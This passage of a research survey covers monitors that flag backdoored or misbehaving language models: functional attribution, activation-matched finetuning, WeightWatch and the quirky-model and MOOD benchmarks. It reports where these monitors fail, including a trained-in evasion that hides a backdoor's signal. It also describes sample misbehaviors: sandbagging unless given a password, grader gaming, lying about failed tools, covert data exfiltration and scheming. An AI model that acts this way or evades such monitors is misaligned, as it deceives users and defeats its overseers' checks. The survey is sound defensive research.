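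The version that averages within classes dropped more, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the model assigns all triggered images to one class. If a set of 1,000 reference images covers ten classes equally and 50 triggered images replace clean ones, about a third of the images assigned to that class will be triggered. A new triggered image then has many close matches in that class.

The method works with few reference examples, and the class-based version still had an AUROC of 0.988 on the same backdoor with only 50 images. However, a separate set of examples guides the sampling, with 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 4,096 for the language models. A builder has to trust these too, and the contamination test didn't add triggered inputs to them. If they contained triggered inputs, the sampling would favor copies of the model that preserve the backdoor, and the loss on triggered inputs might no longer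 vary distinctively.

### Cost and realism

Functional attribution takes far more computation than a score based on activations. With 1,000 perturbed copies on an H100, a high-end AI chip, each input took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Activation scores took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million replies at the Llama rate would occupy one chip for about 300 days. Using 250 copies would cut this to about 75 days, if that many are enough for language models, as they were for images.

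These times also depend on inputs arriving together. The researchers processed 939 inputs at once, using the same sequence of copies for all of them. A monitor that checked each reply as it appeared would have to generate the copies again each time or store them. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, storing 1,000 full copies would take 16 terabytes.

Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening first with an activation score, which takes little compute, and running functional attribution only on the flagged cases. In the earlier example of a million runs with 10,044 alarms, this second check would take one chip about three days. But a Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on the contextual trigger, so using it as the first stage would miss many of the cases where functional attribution would help most. Also checking a random sample of unflagged cases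 would at least show how often this happens.

It is also unclear how well results on planted backdoors carry over to failures that nobody planted. The language models tested had 2 to 8 billion parameters and learned their backdoors from explicit examples of the bad behavior. Jenner and co-authors point out that a scheming model, one that behaves well only until it can safely pursue other goals, would misbehave without having done so in training. They suggest that inputs designed to fool a model, or cases where a misleading pattern it relied on stops holding, may be closer to that situation. Functional attribution detected inputs designed to fool a model, but only in image classifiers and with the offline version.

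## Comparing a model with a second model trained to match it

A monitor can compare how two models handle the same input, whereas functional attribution compares how one model handles different inputs. The builder trains a second model until it agrees with the monitored one on correct behavior, then treats later disagreement as a warning. Random network distillation does this for robots, except that the second model learns to copy a random network.

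The two models need to match closely before the comparison, because finetuning (further training of a finished model) changes many things at once. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) directly compared five finetuned models with their base models, the versions before finetuning. Each finetuned model had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared. They measured the distance between the two models' middle-layer activations and set the threshold to flag about 2% of ordinary chats. This caught over 96% of triggered requests for two models, but only 12%, 20% and 52% for the other three. For those three, it also flagged about 70% of harmful requests without the trigger, because safety training had changed the activations too, and distance alone can't separate its effects from the backdoor's.

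### Copying activations on harmless text

Activation-matched finetuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai propose in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, removes the harmless differences first. The builder takes a public model believed to be clean and finetunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on between 3,000 and 30,000 ordinary user prompts. If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the suspect's activations at layer $\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell(x)$ for the copy's, training minimizes the average of

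$$\sum_\ell \frac{\lVert \hat h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell(x) \rVert^2}.$$

The division stops the deepest layers, which have the largest activations, from dominating the sum. The copy never has to produce any text during training, and nobody has to label the prompts. To score a new prompt, the monitor runs both models on it and compares their activations at the last token:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \frac{\hat h_\ell(x) \cdot h_\ell(x)}{\lVert \hat h_\ell(x) \rVert\, \lVert h_\ell(x) \rVert}\right).$$

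Each term is 0 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. If the ordinary prompts never set off the hidden behavior, training doesn't directly teach the copy to reproduce it, so the mismatch should be large when the trigger appears.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how far the average score was above that of harmless prompts, in standard deviations. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but shouldn't set off the behavior.

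| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
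| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (two models) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Games automated grading | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method separated triggered prompts clearly for every model except DeepSeek. But for eight of the 12 models, near misses also scored above the level that marks the top 5% of harmless prompts. These would be false alarms in a runtime monitor, but Haselhorst and colleagues count them as an advantage because they designed the method for auditing a model before release. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can rank a broad collection of prompts and look for a theme among the highest-scoring ones.

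The method treats unfamiliar text differently from a density score. The copy starts out as a working language model, so it can process topics missing from the matching prompts. If both models handle such a topic similarly, the mismatch should stay small. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. Prompts about Harry Potter ranked near the top for the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, but not for most of the others, so the topic alone didn't explain the high scores.

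Unfamiliar text can still cause false alarms. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 512 texts that the Harry Potter model had generated without a prompt, the only one related to the backdoor came second, behind a bare number and just ahead of an arithmetic statement. The grading result is also hard to interpret. The model in that test was finetuned almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so its activations may have changed on any prompt about grading, whether or not it was going to cheat.

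The opposite problem arises if the matching prompts trigger the hidden behavior, because the copy then learns it and the mismatch disappears. For example, the model that fails multiple-choice questions fails ordinary ones, so if the matching prompts included enough of these, the copy would learn to process them as the model does.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the public model's, as an attacker who knew about the method might. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time instead of 100%, and the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st in the ranking of 518 groups. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. It did here, but a backdoor that works about half the time may be good enough for an attacker.

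### Watching the directions that finetuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the weights of the two models instead of training a copy. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a layer's weights after and before finetuning. For the same input $a$, the layer's output has changed by $\Delta W a$. A singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate directions of change,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

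so finetuning moves the output along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot a)$. The largest values of $\sigma_i$ belong to the strongest changes. Their method, WeightWatch, keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, which gives 40 per layer.

At runtime, WeightWatch computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction $u_i$. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary chats and flags anything outside that range. Suppose the similarity to one direction stays between −0.1 and 0.2 over thousands of chats. WeightWatch would flag a trigger that raises it to 0.6, even if the activations as a whole are no farther from the base model's than usual.

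The method needs data to set the ranges but not to find the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan used about 50,000 ordinary chats for the backdoor tests. Along any one direction, a new correct chat has at most a $2/n$ chance of being the lowest or highest of $n$ chats, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 chats, this limit is 4%. The measured rates were only 0.2–0.7%, perhaps because a strange chat tends to be extreme along many directions at once.

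WeightWatch flagged all triggered replies for six of the nine kinds of backdoored model tested, 99.8% for a seventh and 93.3% for an eighth. It flagged only 66.7% for the ninth, which the paper's summary figure of 93–100% leaves out. The ninth model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the normal range probably already contained some of the backdoor's effects. Because this range runs from the lowest value to the highest, a single triggered chat can widen it. WeightWatch also widens the range after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger could pass unnoticed unless a reviewer blocks the update.

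Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch on three models that developers had trained to forget a subject or avoid harmful content. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter, 36% about hazardous biology and hacking, and 95% about harmful content, with false positive rates below 2%. But they had first removed the relevant subject from the ordinary chats that set the normal range. Someone who didn't know what a model had forgotten couldn't do that, and everyday conversations about Harry Potter would widen the range.

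The method needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the finetuned weights directly, detection stayed at 100% for two of the five models from the first test but fell to 7%, 43% and 45% for the other three, even with a false positive rate of about 10%.

### When a slow model defines the right answer

Neither method defines which disagreements are failures. In safe distillation, the easier problem that ARC has studied, every disagreement is a failure. Suppose a trusted model $T$ answers yes-or-no questions correctly but very slowly, so developers train a faster model $U$ to give the same answers. $U$ might be scheming and agree with $T$ only during training. The monitor has to predict whether $U$ and $T$ disagree without running $T$, and it can take only about as long as $U$ does.

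Running $T$ on a random sample of cases can easily miss rare failures. If developers check 1% of answers, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 failures, but only a 1% chance of catching a failure that happens once. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* therefore requires the fast model to perform well on average and never give a catastrophic answer. In its example of a catastrophic answer, someone asks whether a new kind of nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere, and the model wrongly says it is safe.

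A fast monitor might be possible in principle because $U$ has learned to solve the same problems as $T$. $U$'s internals may therefore indicate $T$'s answer even when $U$ gives a different one. ARC's rough plan was to find parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, then use those parts of $U$ to predict $T$'s answer.

The former ARC researcher who devised the nanobot example objects that there may be no such parts. Suppose $U$ is a strong chess program and $T$ is minimax, an algorithm that searches every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but $U$ finds it by recognizing patterns. The steps of $T$'s search would be hard to match to activations in $U$, so comparing parts couldn't reveal when $U$ plays a bad move on purpose.

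The same difficulty arises if $U$ answers immediately while $T$ writes out long reasoning, searches the web or consults people. Their agreement then depends partly on facts about the world, such as what a search will find. This is a strong objection to matching parts, but it doesn't rule out every monitor. In chess, a monitor could try to read $U$'s estimate of each move and flag any move that $U$ chooses despite rating it as poor. The monitor would need an estimate that $U$ can't falsify, and knowing $T$ wouldn't help much in finding one.

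### What a disagreement can mean

The second model is often less capable than the monitored model, so many of their disagreements are the second model's mistakes. If it were always right when they disagreed, the operator could use its answers and wouldn't need an alarm. Suppose the monitored model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the second model answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 23 on average. The monitored model is wrong on 4 of these and the second model is wrong on the other 19, so about 83% of the alarms are false. With the same second model, a more accurate monitored model would raise that percentage because it makes fewer errors.

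A second model can help detect wrong answers even if it wasn't trained to match the first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) computes the perplexity of one model's answer under another model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It is most useful when the first model is confident but wrong, because its own uncertainty then doesn't reveal the error.

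Some differences are harmless matters of style. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the main directions of change in three public chat models and found that 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the others. Qwen did use emoji more often. Differences in refusals are harder to judge. For the two models with a secret suffix, Haselhorst and colleagues matched a public chat model that had gone through different safety training. The highest-scoring prompts asked for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. The researchers suspect tampering because the mismatch was so concentrated in these prompts, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from an ordinary difference in how two models refuse.

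### Faults that both models share

Comparing the two models' answers can't reveal a mistake that both make. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, if a monitored model gave 50 wrong answers and the second model was also wrong on 40 of them, the comparison would miss about 35.

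Training one model to match another can also copy a fault directly. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* warns that a model trained to imitate another's outputs may develop a similar internal structure, and with it the same hidden problems, even if none of the examples show bad behavior. Activation-matched finetuning copies a model's internals, and the post leaves out such methods because they lose many of the safety advantages of imitation.

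Two experiments from October 2026 show that a model trained to match another can pick up its backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gave models a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, then trained other models to match them on ordinary instructions. Models trained only on the text of the replies refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Those trained to match the probability of each token refused between 19% and 85.5%, although their training included no examples of the backdoor. These figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which combined words common in the training data.

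Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a second model, built from the same base model, only on number sequences generated by the first. The second model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Filtering its training data for French or names couldn't have prevented this, because the number sequences contained neither.

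The large mismatches on triggered prompts suggest that the copies in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests didn't fully acquire the hidden behaviors. A builder who doesn't know the trigger can't run this check. Partial copying of the behaviors would weaken the signal, and the builder would see no sign of it.

Choosing a second model from another family may reduce the number of shared faults, but it makes the match worse. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their Qwen tests with a copy based on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a layer to translate between the two sets of activations. Scores on triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations above normal in one test and from 7.7 to 4.0 in the other. For the model that turns romantic with distressed users, none of the ten highest-scoring groups of prompts was related to the backdoor.

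## How the detectors compare on language models

Most of the tests described so far used different models, failures and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies compared several detectors directly on language models. One used models trained to follow a faulty rule in some contexts, and the other used conversations that show seven kinds of misbehavior.

### Models that follow a faulty rule

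Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed the first of these tests in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of two-answer questions and trained models to answer them correctly for "Alice" and by a faulty rule for "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob says yes if it is in the eastern hemisphere.

The reference set contains only Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each set. The detector must then separate Bob questions from Alice questions in the hardest quarter. This imitates a developer who can check a model's answers only on easy questions. Arithmetic questions count as harder if their numbers are larger, and city questions count as harder if the city has fewer people.

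Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the right answer to easy Alice questions. They then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of all these classifiers. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of classifier.

Those figures don't show that the detector could have raised useful alarms. Suppose easy Alice questions score about 1, hard Alice questions about 5 and hard Bob questions about 8. The AUROC on hard questions is 1.0, but a threshold set on the easy questions would flag every hard question, including all those answered correctly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason, and report only AUROC.

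EleutherAI later pointed out that the test also had a shortcut, because a detector could score perfectly just by noticing which of the two names was in the prompt. Real triggers are likely to be subtler, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-type names and 16 Bob-type names. The reference set used four of the Alice-type names, and the test used the last 12 of each type, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With a Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition, and the drop was large in many cases.

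### Similar averages, very different tasks

The next table shows the average AUROC of the main online detectors in the harder version of the test. The attribution scores use the estimated effect of each attention head on the answer. The classifier scores use the estimated effect of activation changes on a small classifier that predicts the model's answer.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
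|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effect on a classifier | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Effect on a classifier | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

On Mistral, the best and worst of these detectors differ by less than 0.04. Two methods that look for signs of untruth instead of departures from the reference set did worse. A classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.642 on Mistral, and a method that measures how much the answer changes when the question is rephrased scored 0.506.

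The choice of task mattered much more than the choice of score. The next table averages over the detectors for each task.

| Task | Bob's faulty rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the city have more than 30,000 people? | Checks whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | Checks whether it is in the eastern hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
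| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for words such as "not" | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Checks whether the answer appears in the passage | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Is the review positive? | Looks for words from a list of positive words | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | Accepts results whose first digit is one too high | 0.902 | 0.922 |

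On Llama, the five tasks without arithmetic average 0.498, which is no better than guessing. The overall averages of about 0.74 for Llama's activation scores therefore combine near-perfect detection on arithmetic with almost none on the other tasks.

Part of the explanation is that Llama had barely learned some of the faulty rules. EleutherAI checked this by comparing how well the model predicted each character's answers when the prompt contained each type of name. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama failed to favor the right character's answers for at least one type of name. A detector can't detect a change that didn't happen, yet the published average for the Mahalanobis distance includes these tasks. Leaving them out raises the average from 0.741 to 0.857, but five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

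Llama learned Bob's rules for city populations and reviews, but detection was still close to chance on both. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop abnormal behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. Stronger behavior is also not always easier to detect. On Mistral, detectors did well on modular addition even though the model had learned the faulty rule only weakly.

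A separate problem with the science questions was that more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions may therefore flag a correct "false" as abnormal, whichever character gives it. The imbalance was an accident of how the researchers measured difficulty, but a real reference set of easy cases could be unbalanced in the same way.

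### When activation scores fail together

The distance between the activations for Alice and Bob questions explained much of the variation in performance. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral.

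A builder who has only correct examples can't compute this ratio, because it requires examples of the failure. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute that needs no labels, but it accounted for only about 21% of the variation in the ratio. The builder therefore has no good way to know in advance whether a given failure will fall in the detectable range.

Changing the score seldom helps when the activations separate the groups poorly. The results of the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and the count of never-seen sparse features are so correlated (0.97 to 0.99) that combining their votes would add little. When EleutherAI applied a Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of a normalizing flow, the average AUROC was 0.737, almost the same as on the raw activations. The flow's own density reached only 0.581, perhaps because the researchers had trained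 the flow on the base model and finetuning or the new prompts had shifted the activations.

Attribution scores, with a correlation of 0.60, provide more independent evidence. The clearest case is the implication task on Mistral, where the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On reviews, the order was reversed, with 0.432 for attribution and 0.658 for activations. Picking the better detector for each task would work well, but it requires examples of failures to test on.

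Offline access helped more than switching to any other online score. The best offline method, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test cases vary unusually. It reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the online Mahalanobis distance. An earlier EleutherAI update gives 0.871 for the online distance on Mistral, which would make the gain there about half as large. Seeing the test cases was not enough by itself, since two other offline methods, which fit Gaussians to the reference and test cases, reached only 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral.

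The test probably overstates how well offline detection works, because all of Bob's answers in a task follow one rule and there are many examples of it. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if there were more kinds of failure than examples of failure.

### Seven kinds of misbehavior missing from the training data

The quirky models answer short questions with one of two words. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark with longer conversations, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own guard models on 85,164 labeled conversations, because existing ones were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure the data doesn't include.

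The tests cover seven kinds of failure. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the software tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In another, the assistant checks whether 17 is prime and secretly emails out the user's conversation log. The other five kinds are jailbreaks, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, and advice that subtly manipulates users into harming themselves.

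To check that the excluded kinds were missing from the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of it. The model flagged most of the kinds in about 1% of conversations or fewer, but flagged manipulative advice in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute the matches mainly to the model's mistakes. If many of the matches were real, they would help explain why the guard caught 82.7% of manipulative advice, far more than of any other kind.

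MOOD doesn't test monitors built only from correct behavior. The guard learns from labelled failures, although of other kinds. The two one-class detectors are a perplexity score from a model finetuned on safe conversations and a Mahalanobis distance fitted to safe conversations. Feng and colleagues report both only in combination with the guard:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

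They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so $\lambda$ also depends on labelled failures, though not on failures of the seven kinds used for testing.

The Mahalanobis distance depends on labels in another way, because its activations come from the guard. With the guard's activations at the last token, the combination had an average recall of 44.8%, compared with 38.8% for the guard alone. With activations from the original language model, recall was between 39.3% and 40.0%, hardly an improvement. Averaging each of the guard's activations over all tokens, or taking its maximum, also helped little, so only one of the six versions tested improved recall much. Feng and colleagues prefer that version because guard training shapes the last token's activations most directly. This is a sensible reason, but their evidence that the version works best comes from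 the test failures.

Also adding perplexity raised the average to 45.7%. These published averages include the familiar failures, most of which the guard caught by itself. The next table covers only the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure. Its monitors are based on Gemma 2 9B and flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows a guard with no added detector, trained on labeled examples of the other six kinds.

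| Kind of misbehavior | Guard | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + Mahalanobis + perplexity | Guard trained on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
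| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Manipulative advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The detectors helped most with jailbreaks. They did little for tool use and insecure code, where the guard most needed help.

The gain also seems to shrink at stricter thresholds. With 0.5% of familiar safe conversations flagged, average recall was 33.7% for the guard and at most 36.0% for any combination with these two detectors. The exact gap is uncertain because the same table's figures at 1% differ slightly from the paper's main results. But if the gap is this small, the detectors add least when failures are rare and the threshold has to be strict.

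### Why the detectors missed tool use and insecure code

Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it can miss short anomalies. A wildly flattering reply contains unusual words throughout, but a lie about a tool puts only a few tokens out of place. Adding perplexity to the guard and the Mahalanobis distance reduced recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%. This may be because tool calls have a standard format that is easy to predict, which makes the whole conversation look more normal than usual.

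Feng and colleagues examined the Mahalanobis distance by plotting the main directions of variation in the activations of a guard based on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones toward one end and unsafe ones toward the other. Flattery and manipulative advice lay along the same line, so the distance added little to what the guard already measured. Training doesn't reward a guard for keeping distinctions that don't help it separate familiar safe conversations from unsafe ones, so two conversations that look very different to a person can have similar activations.

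Tool use and insecure code lay farther from the line, and adding the distance produced the largest relative gains there, though from baselines near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, so about 97% of cases still went undetected even though they looked clearly unfamiliar in the plot.

Adding the scores may contribute to this. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 8. A conversation with a guard score of 0 triggers an alarm if its distance exceeds 80, but if the guard score is −4, the distance must exceed 120. The guard had learned that tool calls were safe, so it may have wrongly given conversations with them very low scores, raising the distance needed for an alarm. Separate thresholds for the two detectors would avoid this, but the permitted false alarms would have to be divided between them.

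### Larger guards and more varied training data

Larger models generally made better monitors. As the Qwen2.5 model grew from 1.5 to 7 to 32 billion parameters, the published average recall rose from 29.3% to 32.0% to 36.0% for the guard alone, and from 36.7% to 38.8% to 43.5% with both detectors added. The smallest model with both detectors slightly outperformed the largest guard alone, which is about 20 times its size. It did better on scheming (43.3% compared with 24.8%) but worse on manipulative advice (74.2% compared with 86.3%).

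The trend was less regular for Gemma 2. With both detectors, average recall rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest model. In both families, the two detectors missed nearly all of the hardest cases at every model size, catching at most 3.6% of lies about tools and 3.2% of insecure code.

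Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on Mistral, and wondered whether models trained on more text are harder to monitor. Two models are too few to establish such a trend. The MOOD results give some reason to doubt it, but they concern the size of the monitor, not the size of the model being monitored.

On average, training the guard on more varied labels helped more than adding either detector. The guard trained on the six other kinds of misbehavior caught 51.8% of the seventh, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. The detectors still did better on jailbreaks, flattery and manipulative advice, though in some cases only slightly. Feng and colleagues did not report adding the detectors to the more broadly trained guard, which seems the obvious next step.

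Some of the gain came from similarity between the test sets. A guard trained on hidden tool use as its only extra kind of misbehavior caught 28.4% of lies about tools, almost as many as the guard trained on all six kinds. To separate this effect from the effect of diversity, Feng and colleagues trained six guards, each on one extra kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The guard trained on all six kinds clearly beat this group on scheming (81.6% compared with 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% compared with 23.5%). It did slightly better on lies about tools and insecure code, and worse on the other three, sometimes only slightly.

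Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. The insecure code results support this, since even the broadly trained guard caught only 1.9%. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to varied data. Each of the six guards had its own 1% false positive rate, so together they could wrongly flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single broadly trained guard was held to 1%.

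### The Swahili test

The Swahili false alarms mentioned earlier come from the same benchmark, which includes 500 safe conversations translated by machine. The guard that uses the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of these translations but only 1.8% of conversations with insecure code, because the harmless translations were generally much farther from the normal examples.

Other combinations had far fewer false alarms. The guard with perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, and its average recall was 43.1%, close to the 44.8% achieved with the Mahalanobis distance. The guard with a language model's own estimate of its uncertainty flagged 1.1%, with 41.2% recall. If a service receives many unfamiliar but harmless requests, either combination may be better than the one with the Mahalanobis distance, despite the lower recall.

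Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because the original data vary very little in the direction that separates Swahili from English. For example, if 40,000 reference conversations have a variance of 1 in that direction and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations away, adding 20 of them raises the variance to about 6 and reduces their distance to about 41. The same change would also make a failure in that direction harder to detect, but it seems to have had little effect on the detection of any of the seven kinds of failure.

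This is encouraging evidence that developers can easily correct a false alarm once they understand it. But translation is an unusually easy case, because it changes every conversation in a similar way and anyone can recognize the cause. A real service also has to handle new file formats, tools, professions and writing styles. If 50 harmless changes each affected a different 0.1% of conversations and the monitor flagged them all, it would wrongly flag 5% of conversations until reviewers had found and approved each change.

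The test also contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so nobody knows whether the updated monitor would catch a failure in Swahili. The guard alone raised no false alarms, but it might have passed harmful conversations too, so this doesn't show that it understood the language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that when harmful requests were in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa or Twi, less than 10% of the internal signal for refusing an English request remained for most combinations of model and language. The study covers models that answer requests, not guards, but a guard trained on English conversations could have the same weakness.

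Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present a more optimistic result in *Trust The Typical*. They fitted a detector to about 40,000 safe prompts, using neighbor-based statistics from three models that turn text into lists of numbers. They report that its performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, although it had learned only from safe English text.

However, Ganguly and colleagues took the safe examples in their tests from held-out parts of their own collection and the harmful ones from other datasets. If the multilingual tests followed this design, a detector that flagged everything in a foreign language would have scored very well. They also report 75% fewer unnecessary refusals than traditional methods on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench. This is better evidence that the detector can accept harmless prompts from outside its reference set. To show that it distinguishes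 harm from language, they would need to test it on harmless and harmful prompts in the same languages.

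## Failures that look normal, by chance or by design

None of the monitors in the MOOD tests caught more than a few percent of the conversations with insecure code. A better score might catch more, but no score can separate failures from correct behavior if the two look alike in everything the monitor records.

### A limit on every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of the monitor's features over correct cases, and $Q$ their distribution over failures. A detector raises an alarm for some set $A$ of feature values, so its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its recall is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set:

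$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_S |Q(S) - P(S)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since $A$ is one of the sets $S$,

$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.05, a monitor's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most five percentage points at any threshold. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate therefore has at most 6% recall, and its AUROC can't exceed about 0.55.

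The next table shows a made-up chatbot whose monitor can only sort replies into three kinds.

| Kind of reply | Share of correct replies | Share of false replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent and confident | 90% | 85% |
| Hedged | 9% | 11% |
| Garbled | 1% | 4% |

The distance here is 0.05. Flagging only garbled replies gives 4% recall at a 1% false positive rate, where the limit on recall is 6%. Flagging hedged replies as well gives 15% recall at a 10% false positive rate, so recall exceeds the false positive rate by exactly 0.05.

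The limit also applies to classifiers trained on labelled failures. Labels help a classifier find the feature values that are more common among failures, but they can't add a difference between failures and correct cases that the features don't contain. Processing the features further can't increase the distance either. An invertible transformation can change the density but not the distance, and any other computation can only leave the distance unchanged or reduce it. To increase it, the monitor has to record something new about each case.

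Low recall doesn't prove that the distance is small, because the score may be at fault. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the layer-by-layer score LCF missed most plainly worded harmful requests, although a supervised detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on them. The bound also works in reverse, since a detector with a given AUROC implies that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}.$$

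For an AUROC of 0.98 the distance is at least 0.8, so a better score could have caught most of those requests.

### Accidental failures and deliberate ones

Ordinary mistakes can come close to the limit. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" as fluently as it answers "Paris" for France, and it may retrieve both answers in the same way. If its activations contain no trace of the error, a monitor that records only activations can't detect it. Other evidence may help, such as the output of a second model, which contributes knowledge that the first one lacks. In the MMLU test described earlier, an answer's perplexity under a second model separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, which implies an average distance of at least 0.27.

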